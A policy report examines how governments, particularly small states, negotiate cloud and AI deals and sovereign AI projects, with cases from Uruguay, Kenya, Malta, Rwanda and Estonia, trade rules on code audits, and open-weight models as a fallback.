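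An AWS spokesperson quoted in TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market* said the CMA had disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition" and that cloud computing had dramatically reduced costs. But a department can save a lot by moving to the cloud and still pay more than it would if cloud companies competed harder, as the CMA's evidence on profits suggests.

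Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found that some services in which the provider manages the underlying machines prevent common attacks and make software easier to update. These services are often the hardest to leave, so a ministry that avoids them to stay independent may make itself easier to hack.

Governments that keep data in their own facilities can also lose it. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took hundreds of public services offline. It also destroyed a storage system that held civil servants' work files, and the files had no outside backup. A hyperscaler would normally offer to copy such files to another site, although the customer often has to choose and pay for this. A well-run national system with a second site could also have avoided the loss.

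In a survey cited by The Next Web, 39% of British companies reported an outage in the past year that began with an American hyperscaler. The figure does not show whether those companies would have had fewer outages on their own machines. But when a hyperscaler fails, it can affect many public services at once, and none of the ministries involved can repair it.

Large cloud firms also attract attackers. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. State Department staff noticed the intrusion first, using detailed activity logs for which the department paid extra. After the intrusion, Microsoft gave more customers access to such logs at no extra charge. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion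 was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

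## How do smaller states fare in deals with technology companies and their home governments?

Britain negotiates with the large cloud companies as one of their bigger customers. Smaller states have less to offer, and their officials may handle only one such deal in a career. The results vary a lot, partly because some governments ask for more than others.

### Google's water use in Uruguay

In 2020 Google announced plans for a data centre in Canelones, Uruguay. In July 2022 Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, asked the environment ministry how much water and electricity the site would use. According to a column published by APC, a network of digital rights groups, the ministry extended its deadlines and then refused, saying that disclosure would breach its agreements with Google's parent company. Pena sued and won. BNamericas' *Google's Uruguay datacenter plans running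 into water trouble* reports that the ministry appealed, arguing that the information was a trade secret.

Uruguay's ministry lost again in 2023, when the appeal court held that the constitution puts information about water ahead of commercial interests. The court also relied on the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty on access to environmental information. The ministry then released half a page of information. The data centre's cooling towers would need 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chile partially reverses Google data center permit over water use concerns*. That would meet the household needs of about 50,000 people using 150 litres each. The half page did not cover other uses of water or what would happen in a drought. Uruguay was then in its worst drought for 74 years, and the authorities were mixing salty estuary water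 into Montevideo's supply.

The ministry had the figure but kept it from the public. The secrecy probably weakened the ministry too, because Uruguay's hydrologists and engineers could not check the company's numbers for it. Officials in rich countries also withhold such figures. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret, according to an APC submission on environmental democracy.

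Google withdrew the original project in 2023. The replacement had one data centre instead of two and a third of the capacity, according to BNamericas' *Uruguay approves reformulated Google datacenter project*. Uruguay's industry ministry told Context, a news site, that the new plan would use less water and energy. The lawsuit gave the protesters a number to argue about, but drought and protest may have influenced Google just as much.

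The second round of negotiation is unusually well documented because journalists at the Uruguayan outlet Amenaza Roboto read the entire permit file. Their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Google's Neighbors* (2026). Google's local company had international consultants and reports hundreds of pages long, while the ministry had a small technical team and took six months to recommend approval.

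The ministry got its way on some points. For example, the site has 27 diesel generators for power cuts, and the consultants proposed to start limiting their emissions once nitrogen dioxide reached 940 micrograms per cubic metre. The ministry insisted on 260, the maximum under Uruguayan rules. But it gave way on others. It asked the company to model a power cut like the 65-hour one in 2005, and the company never did. It also approved the permit without data sheets for the generators, which could push nitrogen dioxide to 17 times the legal limit if they all ran at once.

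Cleaner generators would have cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 90%, but the consultants rejected them mainly because they would cost another $16.3 million. In *A new data center in Latin America*, López reports that Google is investing more than $850 million, so the extra cost is about 2% of the investment. A ministry with its own generator specialist might have noticed that the consultants calculated this cost in 2021 for a different engine and that the file contains no updated figure.

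Uruguay gets the investment and about 50 permanent jobs. The site is in a free-trade zone, where companies are exempt from most national taxes, and at full capacity it will use about 5% of the country's electricity. The ministry deferred the detailed emergency plan and much of the noise monitoring until the site opens, and the permit sets no penalties for breaking its conditions. Construction was nearly finished in May 2026, so Uruguay will soon find out whether it gains leverage once the site is built, as Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts.

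Amenaza Roboto used an AI assistant to search the file and checked the assistant's statements against the original documents. Of the 64 statements, 62 were exact and two had small errors. An overstretched ministry could do the same while it still had time to act on the answers.

### Microsoft, G42 and Kenya's power supply

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 announced a package of investments in Kenya, starting at $1 billion. G42 and its partners would build a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, which Microsoft would use to sell cloud services across East Africa. TechAfrica News (2024) reported that the parties would sign a letter of intent that week. The American and Emirati governments supported the deal.

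Ruto has since recalled that "we clapped" at the signing, and that Kenya learned only afterwards that one data centre needed 1,000 megawatts when the whole country had 3,000 (Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls Due To Lack of Power*). This overstates the immediate problem, because the first phase needed about 100 megawatts and 1,000 was the long-term goal, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment*.

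The larger figure was also public. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce $1 billion digital investment in Kenya* noted that in March, two months before the state visit, G42 had signed a deal with a Kenyan company for a one-gigawatt data centre. Somebody in the government could have compared that number with the national grid's capacity before the announcement, but apparently nobody did.

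Kenya also disagreed with Microsoft and G42 about payment. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported that the companies had asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year. Talks broke down when Kenya could not offer as much as they wanted. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the amount the companies asked for remains secret.

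Such a guarantee transfers the risk of low demand from the company to the government. If Kenya promised to buy $50 million of computing a year and its ministries used $20 million, taxpayers would pay $30 million a year for computing nobody used. The companies had a reason to ask, because a data centre without a large early customer may stand half empty for years. But to judge the offer, Kenya would have had to forecast its public bodies' cloud use, when even the British government cannot total what its own bodies spend on the cloud now.

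Kenya's Treasury provided a check on the data center deal that the summit had not. According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), the Treasury did not approve a concept note that the technology ministry had sent it to unlock funding. Semafor's writer sees the affair as a warning about letters of intent, which politicians often rush to sign so they have something to show.

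Sources disagree about the project's status. Semafor wrote in May 2026 that it was unlikely to go ahead. John Tanui, the senior official at the information ministry, said it had "not failed or withdrawn" and that talks on its structure and power supply continued (Jaiswal (2026), for Reuters). Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, also denied that the government had suspended it (Lusige (2026), *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*). But in August Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it as suspended. In September Microsoft put a specialist in government relations in charge of East Africa. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, called the project she inherited the company's most stalled in Africa.

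Kenya does not have its data centre, but it also avoided a long commitment that it might not have been able to afford. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that another company, Amaco of Greece, wants to build a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid. This is also only a proposal, and Kenya's officials might usefully ask who will guarantee its revenue.

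### What developers' national agreements contain

Frontier developers also sign agreements with countries. OpenAI has worked with Malta, Estonia and Greece, among others, under its OpenAI for Countries programme. Anthropic has signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda.

| | Malta | Rwanda | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google |
| What people get | A year of ChatGPT Plus after a course | Claude for government developers, 2,000 licences for teachers, training and credits | A tutoring app for pupils, and ChatGPT and Gemini for teachers |
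| Price | Secret | Not announced | €4 million budget for the whole pilot year |
| Right to test | None announced | None announced | Continuous checks of the app's behaviour |
| Data terms | Not published in full | None announced | No training on pupils' conversations |
| Means of leaving | None announced | None announced | A second supplier already in use |

Malta's May 2026 agreement with OpenAI was the first to offer a paid chatbot to a whole population. OpenAI (2026) announced it without stating the price. In October an opposition MP, Darren Carabott, asked the economy minister to put the agreement before parliament. The minister refused because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott read it in confidence (Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*).

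Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Malta got a good price. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* calculates that ChatGPT Plus for every resident would cost about $130 million a year at the list price. By November, only about 32,000 people had finished the course, and a year's subscription for them would cost less than $8 million. Malta has risked little if it pays per user, but if it agreed to a flat fee based on the whole population, it may have paid for many accounts that nobody opened.

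Malta has also not announced what happens when the free year ends. The government could pay again, or users could pay for themselves or return to the free version. Emerging Europe quotes the AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais, who compares the deal to how Amazon and Microsoft locked in cloud customers by giving them free credits. Lock-in seems weaker here because a person can switch to another chatbot in a few minutes, but the people who took the course will have spent a year getting used to OpenAI's product at public expense.

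OpenAI gives American governments clearer terms. In September it published an offer to federal, state, local and tribal bodies that waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). California signed up on similar terms, months after making a comparable deal for Claude (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). These are business products, so the prices do not transfer directly to Malta. But they show that OpenAI can disclose a government discount, and the next foreign government to negotiate with it can use them as a starting point.

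Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic covers health, education and software for government. Anthropic promises to support the country's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and to provide tools and training for public-sector developers. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, gives much the same account as Anthropic does. Neither party appears to have published the memorandum itself. Both accounts mention Rwanda's ownership of the work or its autonomy, but neither describes a right to test models, control over data or help with moving to another supplier.

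Such rights can matter even when a poor country receives free tools, though it would be hard to argue that Rwanda should have refused them. Anthropic gains users, experience in a new market, and a government that builds its first systems on Claude. Rwanda would face costs later if its ministries depend on those systems when the credits run out. Anthropic also had more experience than Rwanda, as Elizabeth Kelly, who runs the Anthropic team responsible, was previously the first director of the US AI Safety Institute.

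Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in 2025, covers about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the government set two non-negotiable conditions for use in schools. The developer may not train its model on pupils' conversations, and the app must recognise signs of distress and direct the pupil to Estonian support services. The app is based on ChatGPT but asks questions where the ordinary version would supply an essay. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the programme's staff adjust the app when it doesn't meet them.

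Estonia also changed its law before the app reached pupils. Its schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until December 2025, so pupils got access in late January, months after their teachers. Another new law treats a pupil's chats as private correspondence, which teachers may not read without consent. Thian adds in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the data stays in Europe and that the programme has its own research and development team.

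Competition between suppliers probably helped Estonia. Its education minister opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic at the start, and the country later made deals with OpenAI and Google, aiming to let pupils choose between them (The Innovator). But the pupils' app runs on OpenAI's technology, and Estonia tests how the app teaches, not what the underlying model could do if other people used it. No one has shown that pupils learn more. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, whose results were due by the end of 2026. Those results need to be read with some care because OpenAI is helping to judge its own product.

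### Would trade rules block an AI audit?

A government that cannot get information through a contract may try to demand it by law, but many trade agreements limit such demands. Governments wrote these limits mainly to stop countries such as China from making foreign companies hand over their technology in return for market access.

A well-known example is Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020. It bars each country from requiring a company from either of the others to give access to its source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software there. A regulator or court may still obtain code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it guards against leaks.

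| What Mexico might ask of an American developer | Probable effect of the article |
|---|---|
| Let officials test the model through its ordinary interface | No obstacle |
| Hand over test results and incident reports | No obstacle |
| Provide source code after a particular accident | Allowed under the exception |
| Provide source code for every model before sale | Probably barred |
| Provide the model's weights before sale | Unclear |
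| Open the code to independent researchers | Barred if it is a condition of sale, unless a regulator's investigation requires it |
| Provide code as a term of a government contract | Outside the chapter, which excludes procurement |

The article would therefore permit most of what auditors do today, but the meaning of two terms leaves some cases in doubt. A standing duty on all developers to submit their code is hard to describe as a "specific" inspection, although a regulator could argue that it examines each model separately. Model weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because no programmer writes them, though a developer might reply that they express an algorithm. The exception is also of little use to a regulator that needs to see the code to know whether there is anything to investigate.

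A small state may be deterred even if its interpretation is right, because defending a trade dispute takes lawyers it may not have. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for one such clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. Under President Trump, it has again asked other countries to accept such limits.

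### Tariffs and digital rules

In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States. Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make them hand over source code or other technology in order to do business. It also agreed not to require American cloud and social media companies to pay part of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. In return, the United States kept its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted 1,711 types of product.

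The White House published the text of its agreement with Malaysia only after the leaders had signed it, so Malaysian companies and researchers could not comment on the wording first. The agreement could also affect the region. Malaysia must consult Washington before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests, and it has been negotiating a digital trade agreement with other South-East Asian states. Indonesia signed a similar agreement with Washington in February 2026, which included assurances about moving personal data to the United States.

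The day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency tariffs behind these negotiations were unlawful. The administration soon imposed other tariffs under different laws. Both countries had given up some freedom to regulate technology in exchange for relief from tariffs whose legal basis was already before the court. After the ruling, it became uncertain whether they would still carry out their side of the deals.

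Canada is much richer than either, but about three quarters of its goods exports go to the United States. It had planned a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada dropped the tax on 29 June and got only a resumption of talks in exchange. The two countries missed their July deadline for a deal, the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35% in August, and Trump broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement.

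Governments do not always yield. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade agreement with the United States in May 2025. But Britain has a larger economy than Canada and depends much less on the American market, so a Malaysian or Kenyan negotiator could not assume the same treatment.

The United States uses inducements as well as threats. In April 2026 it opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies compete for federal support to sell chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the government to make these packages more attractive by including open-weight models, giving local companies a larger role and helping with the cost of confidential computing. Confidential computing keeps data hidden even from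 the cloud company that processes it. A foreign ministry could ask for these terms when negotiating a package.

CNAS cites Honduras as an early success. MeetKai, a Californian company, built the country's AI platform through Hondutel, the state telephone company. But by CNAS's account, the benefits went largely to MeetKai, which gained regulatory standing and access to the government.

### Scarcity and strict terms

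Singapore has little land and must import nearly all its fuel, and it turned these limits to its advantage. In 2019 it stopped approving new data centres. In 2022 it reopened applications for a small amount of capacity and made companies compete on energy efficiency and economic contribution. The government received more than 20 proposals and chose four, which shared about 80 megawatts, less than the first phase planned for Kenya.

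In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator similarly decided that large new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their own demand and obtain most of their electricity from renewable sources. It did so because data centres already used more than a fifth of the country's electricity.

A shortage of electricity stopped a deal in Kenya but helped Singapore get better terms, because many companies badly wanted to be in Singapore for its banks, undersea cables and existing customers. This advantage was limited, since much of the excess demand moved a few kilometres across the border to Johor, in Malaysia.

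Chile got a better data centre design from Google through its courts. Google received initial approval for the $200 million project in Santiago in 2020, during a long drought. In February 2024 a court made the company revise its application to account for climate change, according to Mendoza (2024). Google proposed to cool the building with air instead of water. This addressed Chile's most urgent problem, water use, though air cooling generally needs more electricity. Chile could insist on changes partly because the data centre had not yet been built.

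Small states have had less success acting together. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) lists regional efforts including a strategy for Africa, a voluntary guide for South-East Asia and several declarations in Latin America, but none commits its members to negotiate as a group. The Escazú Agreement was more useful in Uruguay because it created a right that a judge could enforce, although it was not written for data centres. Estonia and Malta have another advantage as EU members, because EU data protection law applied to their suppliers before any talks began.

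### How typical are these bargains?

These cases are a poor sample because of how they came to light. Uruguay and Chile have courts that rule against ministries, and Kenya has officials who talk to reporters. A government that accepted bad terms and controls its press would not appear here, nor would one that got an excellent price and promised to keep it secret. Journalists also write more about a billion-dollar project that stalls than about one that opens on time.

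Size alone does not determine the terms a state gets. Malta and Estonia are both small, fairly rich members of the EU, and both dealt with OpenAI within about a year of each other, but Estonia published its budget and set conditions, while Malta kept its agreement secret. Estonia is a poor model for most states, though, because it has been building digital services since the 1990s and the OECD regards public policy on AI as one of Estonia's strengths. The two countries also wanted different things, since parents may insist on protections for teenagers that adults do not demand for themselves.

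A better test would start from a complete list, such as every national agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, and record each agreement's price, data terms and any right to test the systems or end the agreement. Much of this record would be blank at present. The governments that signed could fill some of the gaps by sharing their terms with one another, unless they have agreed to keep them confidential.

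## Do national AI projects reduce dependence?

A government that dislikes the terms on offer can try to build some of its own AI. Since 2023, many governments have started "sovereign AI" projects to gain more national control over computing, models or data. Such a project can reduce one kind of dependence without reducing another. For example, a country may host a data centre that a foreign company owns, or own one that runs on foreign chips.

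### Location, ownership and chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, measure a country's position at three levels: how much AI computing sits on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford, examined nine cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the global market. Three are American, three Chinese and three European. For each provider, the team recorded which cloud regions offered AI chips. (A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres that a customer can choose as the place to run its work.)

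ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a study found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* gives the study's result for chip suppliers.

| What the country has | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| A cloud region with AI chips on its territory | 33 countries |
| Chips there that are suitable for training models | 24 of the 33 |
| Such a region run by a domestically owned company | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
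| AI chips from a domestic supplier | The United States and China |

In Africa only South Africa had a region with AI chips, and in South America only Brazil did.

The census counts each region once, whether it holds a few hundred AI chips or many thousands, so its totals are a poor guide to computing power. The EU had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 26, although the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, for an earlier version of the census in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, and none would or could say how many chips each region had. The census also omits government supercomputers, private clusters such as Meta's, and small local cloud companies, so it may miss some of what a national programme has built.

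Comparisons over time are also unreliable. The earlier census, from October 2023, found 101 regions with AI chips in 30 countries. Much of the increase since then is in the EU, which went from 11 such regions to 27, but the later census added three European providers. The 2023 census also counted Argentina, Chile and Peru as having AI chips, while the later one did not. All three had only a chip that Nvidia launched in 2017, which the providers may have retired or the researchers may have stopped counting.

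The OECD has since automated the method. Its software queries seven providers and sorts their chips into four tiers by capability, but it still cannot determine how many chips they have. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the combined American and Chinese share of computing power for frontier AI at about 90%, which is a better guide to dependence than a count of regions.

A government has a legal claim over a data centre on its territory, but it may not control it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that control depends on the government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The operator's home state may have a competing claim.

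### What governments are building

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* indexes national projects that have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index listed 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one project in January 2023. Of the 184 projects, 59% are for infrastructure such as data centres, 32% for models and 9% for data.

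A project can qualify for the index even if a foreign company runs it. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, for instance, has a $3.54 billion budget and uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a cloud that the American company Oracle operates. The index gives it the same weight as a University of Cape Town project with a grant of about $4.2 million, which is meant to serve 100 researchers in its first year. Two in five of the countries have only one project.

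Investment is a better measure than the number of projects. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment. These figures are rough, and CNAS warns that its totals mix money already spent with announced plans, some of which will never become data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski's list of national programmes includes Kenya's geothermal data centre, which has stalled.

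More than three-fifths of the projects name at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no foreign partner is rising, and since January 2026 about half of new projects have named none. But a project that names no foreign partner can still depend heavily on foreign technology. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 language model from scratch, and the model's entry in the index lists only Korean partners, but the consortium used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of all the infrastructure projects in the index.

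National models often start from someone else's. CNAS tracks about 63 model projects, and 25 of them disclose the open-weight model they began with. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25. Another 21 projects trained a model from scratch, which leaves about 17 whose origins are not public. (CNAS's August commentary puts the from-scratch share at about 40%, but 21 out of 63 is a third.)

Training a model from scratch gives a country the most control but the least capability. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion. A small model can still suit a narrow task. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

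CNAS concludes from the data that Washington should become the world's preferred partner for such projects. A foreign ministry might instead conclude that it should ask who supplies the chips, the operator and the base model before it calls a project sovereign.

### What a "sovereign" product hands over

American technology companies now sell sovereignty as a product. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI offer under that name. They relied on public documents, mostly the companies' own, so they could compare the companies' promises but not inspect the contracts. Their institute at Stanford has received money from all of these companies except OpenAI, and one researcher is a consultant to Google. They nonetheless conclude that the products usually change the form of buyers' dependence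 on the sellers and seldom end it.

The three cloud companies sell services with several degrees of separation from their own operations. In the least separate version, the hyperscaler still runs the cloud but keeps the data in the country and may let the customer hold the encryption keys. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that such an order could reach them. In the next version, a local company operates the cloud using the hyperscaler's technology. France has two such companies. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. This arrangement protects data better from American demands, but the operator still needs Google or Microsoft for the underlying software. The strictest version has no connection to the hyperscaler's global network, and governments buy it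 mainly for defence and intelligence.

OpenAI sells governments access to its models through OpenAI for Countries, which had 18 initiatives by June 2026. A government can have ChatGPT adapted to its language and sometimes hosted on its territory, but it cannot inspect or retrain the underlying model. OpenAI can also change its plans, as it did when it shelved a large British data centre project, and the British government could do little about it.

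Nvidia goes furthest in promising ownership. Its "AI factory" is a ready-designed data centre with chips, networking and software. A national telecoms company often runs it. Meinhardt and colleagues found planned or built AI factories in 25 countries. In Ecuador, the telecoms company Telconet uses one for purposes such as urban safety.

| Layer | What the buyer controls | What stays outside its control |
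|---|---|---|
| Site and power | The building, the operator and the electricity supply | Little |
| Chips | The machines it has bought | New chips, which need Nvidia's agreement and sometimes an American export licence |
| Software | Its own programs and settings | Updates, and licences for some tools |
| Models | Any open weights it has downloaded | Nvidia's future models |
| Data | Where it is stored and who may read it | Little, if no foreign company can access the system |
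| Skills | Whom it hires | Courses that teach Nvidia's own tools |

The buyer gains the most independence in data and daily operation. If the United States barred Nvidia from dealing with the country, the machines would keep running, and the country would feel the loss gradually as chips failed or became outdated. Customers of Claude Fable 5, by contrast, lost access within hours in June. Export controls have already delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

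The software ties the buyer to Nvidia in a less obvious way. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) examines NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building models. NeMo is free to download, but using it in a working service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. A government with 1,000 chips would pay at least $4.5 million a year. If it later switched to cheaper chips from AMD, it would have to rewrite much of its code. British departments face the same lock-in with their cloud providers.

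An AI factory therefore replaces dependence on a service with dependence on an equipment supplier. This is a real improvement for a government that mainly fears a sudden cut-off or a foreign court order, but it does much less for one that wants to reduce what it pays Nvidia or buy from someone else.

### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions under which British and American companies produced oil in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The host government granted land and received royalties. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas. Negotiating over a formula favoured the side with more accountants and kept the talks away from the larger question of who should control the oil.

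In the 1970s producing countries took over much of the industry, but ownership did not immediately give them control, because they could not easily scrutinise what the foreign companies were doing and still relied on foreign expertise. Local workers had learned to operate particular companies' machinery, while research and engineering stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues see the same risk when Nvidia trains a country's engineers, as it has done with more than 100,000 developers in India. They suggest that governments measure how much of the training would still be useful with another supplier's equipment. A ministry could do this before signing by asking for the syllabus.

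Yew and colleagues acknowledge the comparison's main limit. Oil companies came to extract something the host country already had, whereas AI companies come to sell something. A host government could threaten to keep its oil, but it has no comparable leverage over Nvidia. Some countries have data that developers want, such as the Icelandic-language material that Iceland gave OpenAI access to as part of a partnership, but most datasets are easier to replace than an oilfield.

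Oilfields also stay valuable for longer than AI chips. A country that seized an oilfield in 1973 could spend decades learning to run it. Saudi Arabia gradually took over Aramco, once an American company, and now owns one of the most profitable businesses in the world. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a country that takes decades to learn will have to buy several generations of them. The history of oil is therefore better evidence for the value of skills than for the value of owning equipment.

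### Can open-weight models serve as a fallback?

Woodward and Rogoyski treat a downloaded copy of an open-weight model as a government's main protection against another order like the one in June, because nobody can take back the copy. How well it protects the government depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and on whether the government can run them.

In the British and American institutes' July assessment, Kimi K3 did better on computer security tasks than any earlier open-weight model but clearly worse than the leading American models. In the 32-step simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, the strongest of which finished the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so those models' results are an upper limit on what an ordinary customer would get.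 Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

In October Moonshot, which makes Kimi, released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, although the model still did far better than K3 on a hacking test. In December the UK's institute reported that OpenAI's newest models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. A ministry that relies on an open-weight model for defence therefore gets whatever skills the developer chose to leave in, and its opponents may have a stronger model.

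For most public services the gap matters much less. Answering tax questions, summarising documents or sorting security alerts does not need the most capable model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a fallback of fixed quality keeps getting cheaper.

Large open-weight models still need a lot of hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. Employing ten evaluators for a year at American prices would cost more, so many states will find it harder to hire the engineers than to fund the chips. A 64-chip system could serve a specialist unit but not every ministry at once.

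Some governments plan to rent a hosted copy of an open-weight model. This saves them from buying hardware but loses most of the protection, because the host can close the service and its home state can order it to. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, have enough computing power to run them, and practise switching over, rather than rely on a distribution channel that someone else can shut.

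Chinese developers now make many of the strongest open-weight models, so a government that uses open-weight models to reduce its dependence on Washington may become more dependent on Beijing. China could stop its companies from releasing future models. A government also has to check the models it downloads, since they may repeat their developer's political line or contain weaknesses that are hard to find. Chinese models still play a small part in national projects. CNAS found them in projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and found almost none before 2025.

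Washington might restrict such models too. In July, amid reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a statement supporting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Several of these companies make money when others run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed ones, did not sign. If such limits applied to American cloud companies, an allied government that hosted its fallback model with one of them could lose that model as well as its main one.

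### Europe's attempt at scale

The European Union has more money and a larger market than any other dependent buyer, so its experience shows how far self-reliance can go outside the two home states. It plans to build gigafactories, which are large public-private computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU would have seven of them, costing about €30 billion in total, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a single American site, Colossus 2, had about 550,000 chips by the summer. Europe will import its chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's.

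The Commission also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025. It wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to make sure the most critical public uses could run on secure cloud services based in the EU.

In October 2025 the Commission published a framework, separate from the Act, for judging how sovereign the cloud services it buys for itself are. The framework has five levels. At level 0 a supplier outside the EU has full control. At level 2 EU law is enforceable but important foreign dependencies remain, and at level 4 the service is entirely under EU control with no critical foreign dependency. The framework also scores suppliers on criteria including who owns them, where their staff work and where their components come from. A smaller government could use a similar scale in its own tenders so that sellers don't decide what "sovereign"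 means.

The top level is very hard to reach for AI, because no European company designs chips that can replace Nvidia's. Requiring it for every service would exclude nearly every supplier, but a low requirement would admit products that are mostly just rebranded. A sensible buyer would vary the level with the use, requiring a higher one for police records than for a chatbot that answers questions about library hours.

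### How much self-reliance is worth buying?

Woodward and Rogoyski do not think that dependent states should try to train frontier models. They recommend a set of cheaper protections:

- use at least two suppliers, preferably from different home states, and keep an open-weight model in reserve
- negotiate with the home state for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies
- build enough domestic computing to run sensitive government work, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars
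- adapt open-weight models to national languages, for a few million dollars each
- spend tens of millions a year on people who can test and operate models
- keep up ordinary computer security, which still stops most attacks

Allies of the United States would find it hard to add a supplier from a different home state. Only the United States and China have frontier developers, so an ally would have to send its requests to a Chinese company, which few would do for sensitive work. The second supplier will usually be another American company, which helps if one company fails or raises its prices but not if Washington restricts them all. In that case, the only protection left is an open-weight model running on domestic machines.

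Tanner and colleagues, who favour "managed interdependence", put more weight on partnerships and on systems that can move between suppliers. They warn that national systems may perform worse than foreign ones, cost more or go underused, and that governments can use the language of sovereignty to protect local companies or control their own citizens. Woodward and Rogoyski also call managed interdependence the realistic goal, and the two positions differ mainly over how much a state should own itself in case its partners let it down.

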